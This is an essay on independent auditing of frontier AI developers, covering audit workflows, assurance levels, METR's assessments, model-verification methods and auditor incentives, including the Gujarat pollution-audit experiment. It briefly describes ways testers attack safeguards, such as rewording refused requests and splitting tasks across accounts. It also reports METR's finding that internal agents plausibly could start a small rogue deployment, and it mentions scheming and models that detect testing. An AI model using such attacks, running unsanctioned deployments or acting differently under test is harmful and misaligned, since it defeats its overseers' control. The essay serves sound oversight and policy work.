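Suppose a developer's system card states that its safeguards stop the public from using the model to help make a biological weapon. An audit of this claim could follow the workflow that Brundage and colleagues propose, with testing methods from *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier developers.

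The auditor and the developer first agree on the scope and the standard. The claim is too vague to test because it leaves open what counts as help, which products it covers and how hard an attacker might try. They might narrow it to say that a biology graduate who spends a month trying with the public product cannot get working instructions for any of 20 listed laboratory tasks. The standard could come from the developer's own safety framework, a law or good practice elsewhere in the industry. The auditor can file her test plan in advance, for the same reason that heart researchers register their trials. She should be free to widen the scope later, since a serious fault may lie just outside it.

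Next she needs access to the product exactly as customers get it and to a version with the safeguards removed. If the second version cannot explain the 20 tasks, the safeguards have little to block, and the claim is true but unimportant. She also asks for the developer's test results, a list of known weaknesses and the names of the people who approved the release. Brundage and colleagues advise auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. Milgrom's sceptical buyer would draw the same conclusion, but an auditor knows to ask for things that a buyer has never heard of.

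The auditor then reruns some of the developer's tests to see whether she gets the same results. She considers whether the tests measure what they are meant to, since a quiz about dangerous germs may test general knowledge of microbiology more than the ability to make a weapon. Finally, she has specialists attack the safeguards. They may reword a refused request, spread it over a long conversation or use an unusual notation for a chemical. They may also split a task into harmless-looking pieces and send them from several accounts. For some of this work they need ordinary accounts, because a developer that recognised the testers could treat them differently from other users.

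Suppose the specialists make 300 separate attempts and all of them fail. If 1% of such attempts really succeeded, the chance of seeing no success in 300 would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. But a product that faced 10,000 such attempts a year could still fail nearly 100 times. The figure also covers only the methods the specialists thought of, and a real attacker will look for one they missed.

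Tests show whether the safeguards work now. To judge whether the developer will keep them working, the auditor inspects records and interviews staff from several teams, because what they do may differ from the written policy. She checks whether the safety tests finished before the developer decided to release the model, looks for objections that managers overruled and finds out who can switch a filter off.

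Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to working with such evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, an auditor at OpenAI would learn less from interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

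The developer then sees a draft. It may correct factual errors and add evidence, but it should not be able to bargain over the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record each of the company's objections and how they handled it, and to send unresolved disputes to an arbitrator. A developer may also use this time to fix a fault that the auditor found. The fix makes the product safer, but the published report should mention it, because otherwise readers will credit the developer for safeguards that it added only because of the audit.

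The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, gets the full report. The public gets a summary, along with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. The summary should give the conclusion, the reasons for it, the auditor's level of confidence and anything she could not examine. For the bioweapons claim, it might read: "In three months we found no way to obtain instructions for the 20 tasks from the public product. We did not examine versions made for individual customers."

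Lastly, the report states what would make its conclusion lapse. The conclusion here would hold for a named version of the model, with named filters, reached through a named product. If the developer relaxed a filter or let the model search the web, the conclusion would lapse until the auditor had checked again. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining a company's management once or twice a year, reviewing its controls after each major release or incident, and using software to watch for changes that can happen any day.

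An audit can be right about everything it covers and still mislead people about the company if it leaves out important risks. For example, the public product may be well protected while a version made for one customer has looser filters, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without any filters. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a developer's models, computers and management together, which is a much bigger job than testing one claim.

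### What each kind of access can reveal

Brundage and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access:

- With *black-box* access, an auditor can put questions to a model and read its answers. She can find out whether an attack gets past the safeguards, but often not why.
- With *gray-box* access, she can also see part of what happens inside the system, such as the model's written reasoning. She may notice that the model recognised a dangerous request and answered it anyway.
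- With *white-box* access, she can examine the weights, the architecture and the model's internal activity. She can look for abilities that do not show in its answers.
- With *outside-the-box* access, she can see the material around the model, including training data, source code and logs, and can use versions without safeguards. She can check whether test questions got into the training data, or count the runs behind a published score.

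In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen found that researchers often could not get versions of models without safety training or examine the filters around the models. They also found that leading developers gave no access to training data. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators still had only the same access as ordinary users at the end of 2025.

The Frontier Model Forum and Brundage and colleagues disagree about how much access auditors should get. The Forum would give an assessor the minimum information the task requires and protect training data and weights. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors deep access and control the risk in other ways, such as having them work on the developer's premises. Minimum access is enough to check a claim the developer has chosen, but it makes it hard to discover a problem nobody has mentioned, because an auditor cannot ask for a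 file she doesn't know she needs.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can distinguish such audits. Each level gives auditors all the access they would have at the levels below it.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What it can detect | Estimated cost |
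|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outside queries to several versions, their written reasoning, a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells her | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps, but not intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, records, samples of logs, interviews across the company | That her samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving her | Carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
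| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs throughout | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | Deliberate deception by a company with ample resources | Several million dollars a year |

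The cost figures are rough estimates. For a developer at California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of that revenue. The time engineers spend answering the auditor's questions may be a larger burden than the fee.

The levels address different problems with self-reports. An AAL-1 audit can expose an honest mistake, such as a dangerous skill that the developer's testers failed to draw out. An auditor needs the records that come with AAL-2 to catch a developer that ran a test eight times and published the best score. Neither level protects much against a company determined to lie. Brundage and colleagues note that even financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

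They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026. They described AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, but thought they might become possible in early and late 2027, respectively, if significant investment began soon. An insurer that covers hospitals against a model's errors might be satisfied with AAL-2. The United States and China would probably need AAL-4 to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement, because each would expect the other to cheat.

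### What outside assessors do now

Outside assessment of frontier models is mostly voluntary, and a few organisations do it. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested some models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's systems.

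Brundage and colleagues describe the conditions for assessors as poor. Up to the end of 2025, assessors rarely had more than a few weeks to test a model and sometimes had only days. A developer might update the model partway through, invalidating the results. In the deepest pilots, METR and Apollo Research could read models' written reasoning and use versions that did not refuse requests, but they saw few internal documents.

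METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) went further by assessing four companies at once. It examined AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used for their own work. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without any person's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities and how the company used and monitored them.

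METR organised the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts would get past the safeguards). It concluded that, between 16 February and 16 March, agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They did not have the means to make one that would be hard to shut down, but METR expected this to change substantially within months.

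No company could have published that conclusion about its rivals, and few would have chosen to publish it about themselves. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked the company which non-public facts METR could disclose, and then wrote the public version. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, and METR considered this an improvement on some earlier agreements.

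The companies had other ways to influence it. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers would not have known if a fifth company had joined and left. They could also black out or anonymise their own information, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

METR admitted that its need for good relations with companies affected some of its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stood by its conclusions, and its candour about these compromises is a reason to believe it. But a report that avoids comparing developers would be of little help to a hospital choosing between two of them.

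METR also reviews risk reports that Anthropic writes about itself, looking for flaws in Anthropic's argument. This is easier than building an independent case, but it depends more on what Anthropic chose to discuss. For the earliest review, in October 2025, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits. In March 2026, after Anthropic revised another report, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the two versions and explained how the reviews differed.

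These reviews are not always favourable. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion, though that doesn't mean the risk was high. Without the review, readers of Anthropic's report would have had no opinion on the argument from an expert who had seen the non-public evidence.

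### Working inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers much the same access that its own risk assessors have. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that the researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

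METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to redact information in a few categories they agreed on beforehand. METR may tell the public whether it thought the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. These terms are much stronger than those of METR's spring assessment, since readers can now expect to hear if METR considers a redaction unreasonable.

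Anthropic divides its assessors into three tiers. METR is the only one in the top tier, and the others have less freedom. Those in the middle tier can publish without permission but do not get the same access as an employee. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR's arrangement goes well beyond AAL-1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale. It falls short of AAL-3, which requires white-box access to every model, because Anthropic keeps the architecture secret.

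Anthropic compared the researchers to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against the company, because large banks have whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, though he still preferred the arrangement to nothing. His objection is strongest against the idea that six people could vouch for the whole company, but they could still examine a few important claims thoroughly.

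### Checking a company against its own safety framework

An outside reviewer can also take on the narrower task of checking whether a developer has kept the promises in its safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* weighs the benefits and drawbacks of such reviews. The reviews should make companies more likely to comply and give outsiders some assurance that they do, but they also take money and staff time, create a risk of leaks and can damage a company's reputation. The paper offers "minimalist", "more ambitious" and "comprehensive" ways to conduct them, so that a company can start small.

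In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, a reviewer with access to OpenAI's records could have examined the substitute tests for autonomy. She could also have found out whether OpenAI settled on its interpretation before or after it knew the results.

If a developer's framework promises little and the developer follows it, an honest reviewer has to report full compliance. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge a company against laws and industry best practices as well as its own promises. They acknowledge that existing laws contain few detailed safety standards, so for now auditors have to rely heavily on best practices that experts have not fully agreed on.

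### The developers' view

The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessment is useful as a complement to a developer's internal work, not a replacement for it. According to the Forum, outsiders can confirm that a developer's tests were sound, try different methods to see whether the conclusions still hold, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. For example, a company with few biologists might ask biosecurity specialists to design a test.

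Good reasons support this position. Internal teams know their systems best, and few outsiders have both the technical skill and the specialist knowledge that a serious assessment requires. Even an exact repeat of a test can give a different result, because a model's answers vary between runs. The Forum suggests that a quick confirmation may be enough for a model with abilities far below a dangerous level, which would free the scarce experts to assess riskier models.

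Brundage and colleagues also regard audits as a complement to internal work, so their disagreement with the Forum is about who controls the audits. In the Forum's account, developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they look. But a developer also makes the first estimate of how dangerous its model is. If that estimate is too low, the developer will order a light check on a model that needs a thorough one. A fixed minimum, such as AAL-1 for every frontier developer, would still catch some of those mistakes.

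### Is the audited model the one that customers use?

An audit of the bioweapons safeguards does not help the public if the developer then serves a different model. Anyone who had the model's files could compare hashes to check that it was the audited model, but most customers of a frontier developer only send questions to its servers and receive answers.

The cheapest check is to compare behaviour. Suppose the audited model answers "yes" to a set of borderline questions 70% of the time, while a cheaper substitute does so 60% of the time. If two sets of 100 answers came from the same model, chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more about one time in seven. With 1,000 answers in each set, that would happen less than once in 100,000 times. The stampr-AI project looks for such changes in models' "fingerprints" from the outside. Brundage and colleagues warn that researchers do not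 yet understand the limits of these methods. Little research has examined whether they can reliably detect a change to a filter or to a model's hidden instructions.

Secure hardware can offer stronger evidence. A secure enclave is a sealed area of a chip that keeps its contents hidden even from the computer's owner. It can produce a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software it is running. The developer loads the model into the enclave and the auditor loads her questions. She gets the results without seeing the weights, and the developer never sees the questions, so the developer cannot train the next model on them. If the chips that later serve customers produce attestations for the same model, she knows the developer has not replaced it.

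Anthropic and AISI have tried a version of this on Nvidia's H100 chips with PySyft, software from OpenMined. The trial used only small models that were not in commercial use. The method also relies on the chip being genuine. At AAL-4, auditors would destroy a sample of chips to check for tampering.

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. It lets one party prove a statement about secret data without revealing anything else about the data. During the audit, the developer would publish a code, much like a hash, that commits it to one exact set of weights. Later, when a customer received an answer, the developer could supply a proof that those weights had produced it. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights. Creating such proofs takes a lot of computation, and Brundage and colleagues judge that they need more research before they are practical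 at scale. They don't price these methods separately, but their estimate of several million dollars a year for the highest levels includes specialised verification of this kind.

None of these methods would reveal a second model that the developer had kept secret. To find one, an auditor would need to account for the developer's computing power. Suppose a developer's chips could have performed 10²⁷ operations in a year and the auditor can trace 97% of them to known work. The missing 3% is 3 × 10²⁵ operations, too few to train a model above California's threshold of 10²⁶. If the chips could have performed 10²⁸ operations, the same 3% would be 3 × 10²⁶, enough to train a model well above the threshold. As developers add chips, auditors will have to trace a larger share of the operations to rule out a hidden model of the same size.

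### Leaks, delays and false confidence

Giving auditors access to a developer's secrets gives thieves more targets. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later probed its internet-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Developers may also worry that an auditor who works for several of them will carry ideas from one to another. Auditors can reduce these risks by using the developer's computers, as METR does at Anthropic, and by dividing the most sensitive material among several people.

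Delay is harder to avoid. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after it published the system card for Fable 5, so an audit of Fable 5 lasting several months could still have been under way when the next model came out. Holding back each release until an audit finished would be expensive, and developers under competitive pressure would push auditors to hurry. METR's solution is to assess the company at regular intervals. In a June progress report, METR (2026) called this much more promising, for risks from misaligned models, than assessing each model when it is released. But some models will then be in use before any outsider has examined them.

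Findings also go out of date. METR's assessment of the four companies covered a period that ended on 16 March, before the earliest of Anthropic's break-ins in April. On 8 May, METR published its review of Anthropic's February claims about automated research. Its review of the August version followed on 5 November, the same month Anthropic released version 5.2 of its models. A late review can still improve the next report, but it doesn't help a customer who had to choose a model in the meantime.

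More assessors would help, but few people combine the technical skill with expertise in subjects such as biosecurity. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics for part-time audit work and having large professional firms subcontract work to specialist groups. They would rely mainly on private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to recruit and keep enough experts.

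Better staffing would not fix the weakness of the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is difficult to be sure results mean much outside test conditions. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies evaluations, said they become less accurate as assessors move from single models to systems of several agents. Results are even harder to interpret when a model detects signs that it is being tested.

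Because these tests are so uncertain, a favourable audit could reassure people more than it should. Many people believe that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, fears a similar misunderstanding in AI, especially if auditors compete for developers' business. An honest AAL-1 report would state that the auditor had spent a few weeks on the model and had taken most of the company's statements on trust, but the hospital is more likely to see the word "audited" in an advertisement than to read the report.

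## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the auditee-pays system, a company chooses its own auditor and pays the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no audit market that worked any other way. This arrangement spares taxpayers the cost and lets the company hire someone who understands its product. But an auditor who depends on a developer for income has a reason to please it, just as the developer has a reason to please its customers, so an audit can have the same bias as self-reporting.

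### How the fee rewards leniency

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years. If a harsh report would lose her the contract, leniency is worth $2 million to her. The earlier condition for truthful reporting, *d* × *F* > *G*, applies to her as well. If there is a 10% chance that somebody exposes a lenient audit, fines and lost clients must cost her more than $20 million to deter her. Brundage and colleagues also warn that bias towards a paying client can be unconscious.

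A developer can also shop for opinions. Suppose that five honest auditors disagree about a borderline safeguard, and that each has an independent 30% chance of approving it. A developer that has to accept the first auditor's verdict has a 30% chance of approval. If it can consult all five in private and publish one favourable report, its chance is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

This works the same way as testing 27 versions of a model and publishing only the best score. More lenient auditors will also get more of the work over time. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, therefore argues that competition between auditors lowers standards, although supporters of private auditing expect it to raise them. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he adds that the problem gets worse if a favourable audit also protects the developer from lawsuits, because the developer then has a reason to do only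 what earns that protection.

Auditors have a reason to protect their reputations by being strict, since a certificate from an auditor known to approve everything is worth little. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test electrical products, for example, and people still trust its mark. Weil explains that a product's buyers are usually the people it could hurt, so they want strict tests. But frontier AI often puts people other than its buyers at risk. Hugging Face had no part in the test that led to the break-in at the company, and OpenAI's customers had little reason to ask beforehand whether such a test could harm another company.

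### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether changing how auditors are chosen and paid makes them more honest comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a certified auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator.

The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, could strike off any auditor who filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

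With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment on all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in two industrial regions. They chose about half at random for a new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
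- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at a sample of those plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

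| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne-particle readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but backchecks found that 59% did. The auditors seem to have made up results that showed plants complying by a believable margin.

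The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms working under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms. The auditors became much more accurate when their incentives changed, although some earlier researchers had argued that auditors closely involved with a client cannot be impartial.

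Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. When Duflo and colleagues measured emissions about six months after the last audits, average pollution at these plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within legal limits hardly changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Plants seem to have cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

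The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. Assigned auditors reported sharply higher pollution when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this reform mattered, but other things could have changed at the same time. Part of the average fall in emissions also came from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had evidence that those readings were genuine. The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

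### Would the same reforms work for AI?

Frontier developers have the same motive as the factories to choose a lenient auditor, but an audit of a model is harder to check. An engineer can return to a factory ten days later, repeat a reading with the same kind of instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. AI has few such limits, two competent teams can honestly reach different conclusions, and the developer may have replaced the model before a second team can test it. If auditors' pay depended on agreement with a second team, they might stick to familiar tests instead of looking for dangers that the second team could miss.

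Backchecks also work better when auditors do many small jobs. If an auditor in Gujarat falsified the results of ten visits, each with an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, the chance of at least one backcheck was

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

An auditor who completes one large audit of a frontier developer each year would face a check only once every five years on average. A regulator could instead recheck a few findings from every audit, such as whether an attack on a safeguard really failed.

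The law in Gujarat also required the plants to have audits, although about three in ten filed no report in a given year. Frontier developers, by contrast, can mostly decide whether to give assessors access, which gives them some influence even over assessors they don't pay, such as METR at OpenAI. A central fund would remove the developer's control over the fee but not over access, so the reform would work much better alongside a legal duty to admit the auditor.

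Penalties also matter, because a developer has little reason to fix a fault if nobody acts on an unfavourable audit. A Gujarat plant that slightly exceeded the limit had similarly little reason to cut its pollution.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Weil compares auditors who depend on AI developers to credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks and other companies that issued complicated securities usually chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. Issuers shopped for favourable ratings, which put pressure on the agencies to be lenient.

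Duflo and colleagues mention two studies that support this account. One compared two teams at the same rating agency, the team that issued ratings for bundles of debt and the team that monitored them afterwards. The monitoring team, which had less to do with winning business, was more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The other study compared an agency that issuers paid with one that investors paid. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

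In 2008 New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies agreed that issuers would have to pay for ratings upfront. An agency that has already been paid has less to lose from giving an unfavourable rating, but it still wants the issuer's next contract.

AI auditors resemble credit rating agencies in the most important respect, since in both fields a few assessors depend on large repeat customers whose products are hard for outsiders to judge. But investors eventually see which borrowers default, so a record of thousands of ratings can expose a lenient agency. AI catastrophes are rare, so an auditor could underestimate the risk for years without anyone noticing. However, an AI auditor can report specific findings that others can test, whereas a credit rating is a single grade.

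### Financial audits before and after 2002

Accountants in the United States largely policed their own profession until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, after its auditor had approved misleading accounts. The following year, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that decides who may audit publicly traded companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. In 2003, the country's securities regulator restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit.

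Congress did not change who hires the auditor. Three former heads of the securities regulator testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed. Brundage and colleagues cite "rubber stamping" by financial auditors before the 2008 crisis, by which time the new audit regulator had existed for several years. This suggests public oversight did not solve the problem, but it does not show how much worse audits would have been without that oversight.

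They want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) also calls for permanent bodies to set standards, and warns that current approaches to auditing AI can be "actively harmful".

Such a body would have a harder job than the PCAOB. An inspector of financial audits can compare an auditor's work with detailed accounting rules that took decades to develop, while AI auditors still disagree about what a good test looks like. AI auditors also have only a few frontier developers as potential clients, while accounting firms have thousands of listed companies, so losing one client would hurt a small AI auditor more than a large accounting firm.

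### The allegations against Delve

Companies that sell software to other businesses often need a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on their security controls. Some leading AI developers commission these reports too. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies get SOC 2 reports, of running a system that faked the checks.

deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, claims to work for one of the start-up's customers and to have investigated with people at others. The article alleges that Delve wrote auditors' conclusions before anyone independent had reviewed the evidence, and that it supplied customers with minutes of board meetings that never happened. It also alleges that almost all customers in the previous six months went through one of two audit firms, which approved reports without real checks. According to the article, Delve first asked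 $15,000 for a SOC 2 report. When the customer seemed ready to choose a competitor, the price fell to $6,000, with a second certification and a security test included.

Delve's founders denied the allegations. In a video, they called the reports "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech (2026), a student newspaper at MIT. One of them, Karun Kaushik, said the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context.

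He also admitted that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of a TechCrunch article. The company promised to drop substandard audit firms and offered customers free repeat audits. It said its document templates were only starting points. Y Combinator, a start-up programme that had backed Delve, parted ways with it.

The allegations remain disputed. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, suggests that such practices are unusual but acknowledges that nobody can tell how widespread they are. If the allegations are true, Delve helped prepare the evidence and influenced who judged it, so the auditor was even less independent than under the ordinary auditee-pays model. Customers in a hurry might not object, because they would get their reports sooner.

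A hospital that receives a SOC 2 report from an AI company can check what the report covers, who did the testing and when. Mondaq also suggests looking more closely at an auditor that finds no incidents at dozens or hundreds of organisations. A low price may be another warning sign, as it was in Gujarat, although good software could make an honest audit cheaper.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
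|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | A fund pays the auditor, so an unhappy developer cannot withhold the fee | The developer may still choose a lenient auditor |
| Random assignment | The developer cannot shop for an opinion | The auditor may lack the right expertise |
| Rotation | No auditor can count on keeping a client indefinitely | Each new auditor has to learn how the company works |
| Cooling-off periods | An auditor cannot go straight to a job at a company she has just audited | Experts may be unavailable while they wait |
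| Public inspection of auditors | A careless or lenient audit is more likely to come to light | Inspectors need much the same expertise as auditors |
| Government evaluators | The assessor does not need the developer's money | The assessor depends on public funding and, without a legal right of entry, on the developer's cooperation |

These remedies work better together. Duflo and colleagues explain that a central fund would do little if plants could still choose their auditors. Random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to pay for the work, and without backchecks an auditor could take both a higher fee and a secret payment. Gujarat already had a form of rotation before the experiment, and auditors still falsified their reports. For companies that take a long time to understand, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year.

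A public body could draw up a shortlist of qualified auditors with no ties to the developer and choose one at random. Fully random assignment would work badly for AI audits because an expert on biological weapons may know little about cybersecurity. The developer could object to a conflict of interest but could not veto an auditor for being too strict.

Money should not be the main obstacle. If frontier developers together had annual revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million, enough for up to 100 audits at AAL-2, which cost $1 million or more each. Who manages the levy fund matters more, because an industry body might prefer auditors who cause its members little trouble. Brundage and colleagues also mention payment by regulators, insurers or large customers, but they do not recommend any one arrangement because there is little evidence on how well each works.

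Weil doubts that public inspection can fix the problem. If a government had enough expertise to second-guess private auditors, he argues, it would have much less reason to use them. That objection is strong if inspectors have to repeat every audit, but they could check only a sample. The Gujarat regulator used a small number of engineers to repeat one in five of the auditors' readings.

Government evaluators need substantial technical staff and funding. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK's AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while its American counterpart has far less. Government evaluators are useful for sensitive work, such as testing whether a model can help build weapons. But they also face political pressure, since a government that wants AI investment may not welcome bad news about a major developer.

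### Making the assessor pay for mistakes

Weil proposes to solve the problem by requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would assess the developer, or hire specialists to do so, before setting the premium. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the risk would have to pay the resulting claims. Insurers would also have a reason to keep monitoring the developer and to demand that it fix problems.

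UL began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers that stood to lose money when faulty wiring burned down buildings. American car insurers similarly fund crash-test ratings. AI developers could lower their insurance premiums by sharing test results and logs, because an insurer will charge more if it cannot tell how risky a model is.

The insurer's incentive weakens for the largest harms. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and its insurance policy pays at most $300 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $3 million. The insurer would have little financial reason to worry about the other $97 million. Weil accepts this, and says that for extreme catastrophes an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would keep public oversight of those risks, require insurers to disclose their assessments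 and make insurers liable for false ones.

A more immediate objection is that insurers may not want to cover AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a news report that state officials had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* names AIG, Great American and WR Berkley among the insurers that have sought to limit their liability.

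These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but developers also struggle to get enough cover. According to CSIS, OpenAI's insurance is reportedly capped at about $300 million, and specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Insurers have little data on how often AI causes losses or how large they could be, and they cannot see how their customers use AI. One faulty model could also cause thousands of claims at once, which makes it hard for an insurer to offset losses on some policies with premiums from others.

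Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that every new risk starts without a history of losses. Insurers can test a live AI model cheaply, which they could never do with a nuclear reactor. Even so, Trout notes, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, whereas a government report had estimated one for every 20,000. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, although he did the research before he joined.

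If ordinary insurers refuse to cover catastrophes, Trout proposes that developers form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would lose money if another caused a disaster, giving it a reason to insist on good safety practices. The industry would be checking itself, but no single company would control the mutual. Failing that, he suggests the government could require developers to buy insurance and push insurers into a joint scheme to provide it.

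Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, are more pessimistic because of what happened with cyber insurance. Trout concedes that secrecy is one of the dangers. After some attacks, insurers provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Insurers want to pay less in claims, and secrecy is sometimes a cheaper way to do that than improving safety. A hospital would learn little from an AI developer's insurance unless the law also required the insurer to publish its assessment.

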